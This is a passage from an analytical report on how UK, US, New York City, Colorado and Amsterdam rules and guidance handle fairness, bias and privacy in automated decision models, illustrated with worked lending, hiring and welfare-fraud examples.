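One part of it, the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, gives the example of a bank that tests a new credit model and finds that it tends to give women lower scores. One possible cause is that the training data contain fewer women, so the model mostly learns the patterns that predict repayment among men. It could then underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often. Another possible cause is that the bank used to refuse women out of prejudice and the model has learned to do the same. Deleting the column for sex may not help with either problem, because other information,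 such as working hours, can correlate with sex.

The ICO also accepts that fairness measures can conflict, and warns that equalising the share of positive predictions between groups may cause more errors overall. To raise group B's approval rate from 40% to group A's 70%, the invented bank would have to approve 150 more applicants. Only 70 of the people it refused in group B would have repaid, so even if the bank picked perfectly, 80 of the new loans would go to people who default. The number of mistakes in group B would then rise from 90 to 100, or to about 170 if the bank picked at random from those it had refused.

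Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. If the model does badly on a minority because its training data include too few of them, more data about them could improve both. But this reduces privacy, since the bank has to gather more information about the people it already serves worst. According to the ICO, data minimisation probably permits the extra data if the organisation can show that they are useful for protecting the minority.

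Several of the ICO's recommendations involve numerical comparisons or limits. A high street bank, for example, could compare its training data with the latest census. An organisation replacing an older system should consider running both systems for a while and investigating significant differences in their decisions for protected groups. It should also set tolerances for its chosen performance metrics and a limit beyond which it stops using the model.

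A stop limit is stronger than anything in the white paper, but its effect depends on the metric. Suppose the bank monitors group B's false negative rate, which is 28% at launch, and sets the limit at 34%. The bank would have to stop the model if the rate rose above 34%, but it could wrongly refuse 28% of group B's creditworthy applicants for years. If the bank instead limited the difference between the two groups' false negative rates to 5 percentage points, it would have to stop the same model on the first day, when the difference is 15.5 points. The ICO's guidance allows either choice if the bank documents and justifies its approach and senior managers sign it off.

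The ICO's guidance interprets data protection law but does not explain how to comply with the Equality Act, and the ICO warns that complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other. Processing that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation. Under the Equality Act, the lower scores for women in the guidance's example might be lawful if using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but the guidance gives no numerical test of proportionality.

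### British law at the end of 2026

The UK's rules on automated decisions have changed since the white paper. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to generally prohibit fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A bank can now more easily let a model refuse loans by itself, though the old restrictions largely remain where the decision uses special category data. Applicants can challenge the decision and ask for a person to review it.

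The safeguards depend on "meaningful human involvement", another phrase with no numerical threshold. According to Arnold & Porter's law firm briefing *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 describes this as active review before a decision takes effect, rather than a token sign-off. A bank could record how long its staff spend on each case and how often they overrule the model. But a low rate of overruling might mean that the staff are careless or that the model is usually right.

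The ICO has been more specific about recruitment. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the regulator expects employers to test their automated tools regularly and review them for bias every month. Employers still need to decide how large a disparity should concern them.

The ICO must also now write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The regulations requiring it came into force on 12 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in October. The 2023 fairness guidance remains available, but the ICO is reviewing it because of the 2025 Act.

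Sources differ on how binding the code will be. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, describes it as non-binding guidance. Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases and that the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. These descriptions can both be correct, because departing from the code would not be an offence in itself but would make it harder for a bank to defend its decisions in a data protection case. Fines in such cases can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

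Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants much more than a code. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls the current law "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which may be less able to find or prevent a fault. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before further national legislation. The proposed agreement would cover four areas: human oversight, transparency, independent evaluation of risks, and beneficial uses. Neither discrimination nor privacy is among them, and the government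 has set no date for a bill.

### An order addressed to agencies

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It set eight principles, including one on equity and civil rights and another on privacy, and gave agencies long lists of tasks with deadlines. The order applied mainly to government (AGORA AI policy database, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, therefore overstates what it did for fairness and privacy by describing it as committing the United States to strong regulation along European lines.

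Section 7 covered civil rights in criminal justice, public benefits and the wider economy. In the passage most relevant to the invented bank, the president encouraged the directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider using their powers to make lenders check underwriting models for bias or disparities affecting protected groups. If the directors agreed, they would still have had to choose a measure of bias or disparity. The order, as published on GovInfo, also stated that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". Existing lending and employment law therefore mattered more to a company than the order's own principles did.

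Section 9 of the executive order covered privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy* quotes the order's concern that AI makes it easier to "extract, re-identify, link, infer, and act on sensitive information". The section directed agencies to examine the personal data they buy from commercial sources and to support research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while limiting what the analysis reveals. It also gave NIST 365 days to write guidelines to help agencies evaluate differential privacy. The guidelines had to describe, at a minimum, the significant factors in a guarantee and the common risks in practice, but the order did not require them to set a maximum ε.

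### From the instruction to guidelines on differential privacy

NIST published a draft on 11 December 2023, six weeks after the order, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. The final version, Special Publication 800-226 by Near and colleagues, followed on 6 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy* notes that the publication arranges the considerations in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes potential hazards. The privacy parameters and the unit of privacy are at the top. Lower levels include the correctness of the software, security and how an organisation collects data, because a small ε gives little protection if anyone can open the original files.

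The guidelines set no required value for ε, because the right balance between protection and accuracy depends on the data and their use. δ has to be very small. The guidelines also caution against judging a guarantee by ε without considering the unit of privacy, and the person is usually a safer unit than the record.

Suppose the invented bank wants to publish each group's false negative rate without exposing any individual. It treats the number of creditworthy applicants in each group as public (720 in group A and 250 in group B) and adds noise to the number of those applicants it refused (90 and 70). A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If one record can change the count by at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If one person can have five records in the count, protecting all five together at the same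 ε takes five times as much noise.

The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each published rate, in percentage points.

| ε | Group A, one record protected | Group B, one record protected | Group B, one person with up to five records protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

At ε = 0.1 with one record protected, the published figures would probably still show that group B has the higher rate. With the whole person protected, the noise in group B's rate is as large as the rate, so the comparison becomes useless. The bank could reduce the noise by limiting each person to two records, but it would then discard information about its most frequent borrowers, who may differ from the rest.

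The table also shows why noise is a particular problem for small groups, which the guidelines discuss as a form of bias. The amount of noise in a count does not depend on the size of the group, so it distorts a small group's result more. To keep the noise in each rate to at most 2 percentage points with one record protected, the bank needs an ε of about 0.1 for group A and nearly 0.3 for group B. A bank that chose ε from its overall results would probably choose a value that suits the majority. A better procedure is to decide how accurate the smallest group's results need to be, calculate the ε this requires, and then check whether the protection is still acceptable.

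Noise sometimes makes a count negative, and replacing negative counts with zero can introduce another distortion. Suppose the bank publishes the number of group B borrowers in each of 100 postcodes that have none. At ε = 0.1, this correction adds an average of 5 nonexistent borrowers per postcode, or about 500 in total. Anyone who used the figures to check whether the bank lends to group B in those areas would be falsely reassured.

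These calculations concern published counts. Training a model with differential privacy adds noise at many steps, which can reduce accuracy much more. Domingo-Ferrer estimates that differential privacy with meaningful parameters can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and doubts that real attacks are effective enough to justify this loss in every case.

### Privacy, accuracy and fairness in NIST's risk framework

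NIST had already connected privacy, accuracy and fairness in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary framework that Congress had asked for in 2020. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including enhanced privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed. NIST warns that organisations will often have to trade one characteristic against another. For example, it notes that when data are sparse, privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness.

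This describes the problem more exactly than either the white paper or the executive order does. For the invented bank, sparse data would mean the 250 creditworthy applicants in group B, or the far smaller number who are also under 25. Noise could make the model worse for them, and noise in the test results could make that harder to detect. Under the framework, organisations should evaluate privacy risk and bias and document the results, but it doesn't specify how much of either is acceptable. A bank could therefore follow it carefully, record that differential privacy had raised group B's false negative rate from 28% to 35%, and accept the increase.

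### What outlived the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in an order that revoked many of Biden's executive orders. Domingo-Ferrer attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw the documents agencies wrote under it. Executive Order 14110 had commissioned guidelines on differential privacy from NIST, which finished them more than six weeks after the revocation.

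NIST's generative AI supplement to its AI risk framework, published in July 2024, also stayed in place after Biden's order was revoked. The framework itself never depended on the order, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

Under the 2023 order, the Labor Department published guidance on avoiding discrimination when federal contractors use AI to hire people. Much of it covered duties under a 1965 executive order that Trump revoked on 21 January 2025. The guidelines on differential privacy lasted better, partly because they explain a mathematical definition that doesn't depend on an executive order.

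Federal agencies now take their main instructions on AI from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace one from March 2024. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, monitor them, and offer people a way to appeal. The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and to mitigate discrimination. The new one has no separate requirement to do so, so an agency has more freedom to decide whether to measure these differences.

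The official meaning of bias has also changed. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles", which concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A model could satisfy these principles and still make more errors for one ethnic group than another. Agencies must still comply with statutes such as the Privacy Act of 1974 and the civil rights laws, because a president cannot repeal statutes by order.

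### Whether anyone can breach a principle

The British argument for principles is strongest where a regulator knows the setting well. A gap in loan approvals, a missed diagnosis and a badly targeted advertisement need different measures, and the FCA is better able than Parliament to choose one for lending. Regulators can also revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute. The ICO's stop limits and the NIST guidelines show that agencies can turn general wording into something an engineer can use.

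But the agency did not choose the final number in either case, and a company that picks a lenient one has not broken a principle. The white paper says its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress". Someone who suspects a bank of discrimination must still use the Equality Act or data protection law, and will find it just as hard to get evidence about how the model treats other people. The claim that nobody can be found in breach is therefore true of the principles but not of these laws.

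The past three years support the critics. In 2023 the government justified its framework partly as a way to make sense of a "complex patchwork" of laws, and in 2026 the human rights committee found much the same patchwork. Ministers have also become less confident in the framework. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson warns against assuming that it "will always be sufficient". The spokesperson was talking about advanced AI, however, so any new rules may not cover a bank's credit model.

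Legislation might not supply a threshold either, as the AI Act shows, but it could make the process compulsory. The ICO's advice that organisations set a limit for stopping a model is a modest example. If the 2027 code repeats this advice, a court hearing a relevant claim against a bank would have to take it into account, and a bank that had never set a limit would have to explain why.

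## New York City's bias audits and the four-fifths rule

In 1978, the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same calculation to automated hiring tools and requires employers to publish the results, but it doesn't include the four-fifths threshold.

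Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a job and selects 300 men (30%) and 210 women (21%) for an interview. The women's impact ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. The tool would have to select 240 women to reach 0.80. The invented bank, which approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, would have a ratio of 0.57, although the guidelines cover jobs and not loans.

A ratio of 0.70 does not prove illegal discrimination. The guidelines let agencies act on a smaller difference if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and ignore a larger one that rests on a handful of people. In court, the ratio can help with only the first of three steps under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets them out:

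1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

As in European law, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes in only after the statistics.

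### How the ratio can mislead

The table compares the impact ratio with the difference in selection rates and with a significance test at the usual 5% level.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Difference in rates | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 9 points | Yes |
| 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 9 points | No |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 10 points | No |
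| 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 point | No |
| 900 of 1,000 | 740 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 16 points | Yes |

The first two employers have the same ratio, but with 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With 10 applicants of each sex, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 1.

The last two rows show a different problem that more data would not solve. An employer that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, far below four-fifths, although the gap affects one woman in a hundred. An employer that selects 90% of men and 74% of women passes, although the gap affects 16 women in a hundred and women are 2.6 times as likely as men to be rejected. Larger gaps can pass when most people are selected. An employer could therefore set a low cut-off for its automated tool, report a ratio well above four-fifths,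 and select more strictly in later interviews.

The ratio gives a woman's chances relative to a man's, and the difference shows how many people the gap affects. Both are valid, but an engineer told to reduce disparate impact would start with the fourth employer under one and the fifth under the other.

### What an audit has to report

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer gives the required notices. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website.

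The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A tool can look acceptable on each characteristic separately but not on the combination. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 black men and 100 black women apply, and the tool selects 30 from each group except black women, of whom it selects 20. It then selects 25% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for black applicants is also 0.83, but the ratio for black women is 0.67.

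Many tools give candidates a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The city's rules for these tools replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone assessed. An auditor can calculate this without knowing the cut-off, but the result may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published figure is still 0.92.

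### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could use that figure in a discrimination claim under other laws. This risk may put pressure on employers, but it also gives them a reason to avoid publishing.

The audit does not have to include error rates either. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and the tool selects 30 people of each sex. All 30 of the selected men are qualified, but only 15 of the selected women are. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet the tool has rejected 25% of the qualified men and 62.5% of the qualified women. The city would have had trouble requiring employers to report these error rates, because employers, like the bank, rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

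Employers' records also often lack applicants' sex or race, because applicants can decline to give them. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. The city does not let auditors infer the missing characteristics from names or other clues. This protects applicants from being miscategorized but can leave the result badly skewed. In the following example, only 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women stated their sex.

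| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 60 of 200 | 54 of 200 | 0.90 |
| Did not state it | 90 of 300 | 51 of 300 | 0.57 |
| Everyone | 150 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 0.70 |

The auditor can calculate only the first row. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems they found while building software for these audits, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but the arithmetic supports their findings.

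Auditors may also exclude a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible because small samples are unreliable, and because the ratio divides by the highest selection rate, so one tiny group can lower every other group's ratio. If a tool happened to select three of the five applicants in such a group, every group with a rate of 30% would have a ratio of 0.50. However, auditors can also exclude a group of 35 people in a pool of 2,000, even if the tool rejected all of them. The auditor still has to justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

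Employers and auditors have some choice over the rest of the data too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets them exclude historical data, such as particular time periods, provided they disclose it. Several employers can also share one audit of the same tool. If one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60, and another selects 10 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, together they select 30% of men and 25% of women. The shared audit then reports a ratio of 0.83, which hides that the first employer's selections heavily favoured men and the second's heavily favoured women.

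The largest gap concerns which tools the law covers. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) says that a covered tool must, among other things, substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that the law does not apply. Employers make this judgement themselves and do not have to publish it.

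### Whether employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required information, searching as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices about the tools from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law. The published results are also hard to interpret because so few employers posted audits. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools have a modest disparate impact, or that employers with poor results did not post them. Such employers might fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the law's fines, which are $500 to $1,500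 per violation and can accumulate daily.

Only 116 public audits were known in early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, in a city with many thousands of employers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

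These are only potential violations, because a reviewer can't be sure that the law applies without knowing how a company weighs a tool's score. Thirty-two companies are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. But the gap between 17 cases in one official review and 1 in the other suggests that the department missed problems that a closer look would have found. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would catch employers that failed to publish a required audit, but they would not set a passing score for the audit.

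### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While New York was collecting impact ratios, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact liability, the legal theory behind them. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aimed to end its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The president could not abolish this liability for employers, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, but he could change how federal agencies handled it.

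The EEOC stopped investigating disparate impact charges in September 2025. On 15 September it told its field offices to close them all by the end of the month, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that it gave people whose charges rested only on disparate impact a letter allowing them to sue on their own. One of them sued the EEOC instead. The agency also cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, whom it would need to build a case about a hiring algorithm. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

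On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It objects mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. For example, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 can reach 0.80 by selecting more people from the disadvantaged group because they belong to it, which is itself discrimination. The Office cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

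A published threshold probably increases this danger, but an employer can also improve its ratio by dropping a requirement that does not help it choose good workers. The 1971 case that established disparate impact liability concerned a power company that required high school diplomas for jobs in which a diploma made no significant difference. The Office leaves little room for this remedy, because it regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an engineer who retrains a hiring model because its impact ratio for black applicants was 0.70 could expose the employer to a claim of intentional discrimination.

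The Office also reads the other steps of the test in the employer's favour. It presumes that hiring criteria relate to the job, and an applicant who proposes an alternative must prove that it would be equally effective, including in cost. If a second model halved the gap between groups but predicted performance slightly less well, the employer could refuse it. Under this reading, the employer never has to give up accuracy for fairness, a trade-off that most of the other texts leave open. Statistics could still help to prove intentional discrimination, but a low impact ratio alone would not be enough.

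Courts do not have to accept this interpretation. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* rejects reports that the liability is dead. But applicants must now bring these cases without the EEOC's investigators, and employers can use the Justice Department's arguments.

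The 1978 guidelines may soon be rescinded. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from its hiring regulations from 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the final rule was scheduled for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued it by early December. Rescission would remove the EEOC's support for 0.80 as the benchmark for impact ratios, but New York's audits would continue because the city's rules contain their own definition of the ratio.

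The EEOC also wants to collect less data. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees must count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal (EEOC, 2026) would also end similar reports from other kinds of employers. The agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and the reports too burdensome. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them. But an investigator can use them to notice that a company employs very few women in a certain kind of job and ask how it hires.

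### Colorado and the federal pressure on state laws

Colorado came closest to a general American law against discrimination by AI. Its 2024 act would have required companies that develop or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to assess the systems' impact every year. The state delayed the act from February to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect.

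SB 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says its duties concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the duty of care and the yearly assessments are gone. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. That maximum is far higher than New York City's, but a company that makes the required disclosures no longer has a separate duty under this law to look for discrimination.

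The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI sued over the original act, and a court order pausing enforcement also covers its replacement. As LawFuel explained in June 2026, the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a longer block, and xAI does not have to file that request until Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules.

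The federal government has also tried to discourage state AI laws. It issued an executive order against them in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and published a legislative proposal in March 2026. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, and GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, found in June that neither had done so. Colorado's legislature did weaken the state's AI law.

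## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city based its fairness test on the model's errors, whereas a New York bias audit can leave out a hiring tool's errors. The city also let journalists examine several versions of the model, so the case is unusually well documented.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, traces the project to 2019, when it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. This gave Amsterdam good reason to be careful. The city wanted to investigate fewer people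 and find more errors among those it did. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

### How the model selected applications

Amsterdam's caseworkers read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' selection by giving each application a risk score and flagging those above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

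The model was an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin indirectly.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these records were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

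### The measure the city chose

Here a positive is a flag, so a false positive harms the applicant. In the lending example, a false positive was a loan to someone who would default. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the group's size. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, because they thought it was mainly about efficiency.

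Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged / all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

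The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. It was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one on the city's measure, and 70% more likely on the false positive rate.

The city's measure looks milder because it divides false positives by all applicants, including those who warranted investigation. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others warranted it. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to its target of 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so among applicants who did not warrant investigation, those who were not Dutch would have been nearly a third more likely to face one.

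This matters less when few applications have anything wrong with them. With base rates of 5% and 8%, for example, if the false positive shares were equal, one group's false positive rate would be only about 3% higher than the other's. The choice between these two measures therefore probably mattered more in the test data than it would have among ordinary applicants.

### Correcting the first version

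In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

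The two patterns may be connected. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. The training data would then have made Dutch applicants look more reliable than they were, and the model could have learned to favour them. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would fit the lower base rate for Dutch applicants in the data.

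The city tried to fix the model by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count more than others. Suppose that 45 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data warranted investigation, or 52.5% overall. A standard method gives these weights:

| | Warranted investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 52.5 / 45 = 1.17 | 47.5 / 55 = 0.86 |
| Non-Western | 52.5 / 60 = 0.88 | 47.5 / 40 = 1.19 |

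After weighting, the rate is 52.5% in both groups, so characteristics common among non-Western applicants become less useful to the model as warning signs. The city's weights worked in the same direction.

The correction worked on the city's measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and people without children had grown. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

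Reweighting also doesn't depend on why the groups differ. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that a gap in error rates can come from a model that predicts less well for one group, from real inequality or from wrong labels. If some labels are wrong, equalising the error rates may not help the right people, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

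### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. The city had wanted fewer applications flagged, but the model flagged more than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding those that warranted investigation.

The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

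| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted, in tests | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighted, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports attributes the large number of flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but the reversal is harder to explain.

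Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of its performance is more convincing because they published the data behind it, though they depended on the city for those data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the GDPR prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals.

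The platform may be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 96 men (12%) and 117 women (14.6%). The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the rate for women would also be 22% higher, but the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

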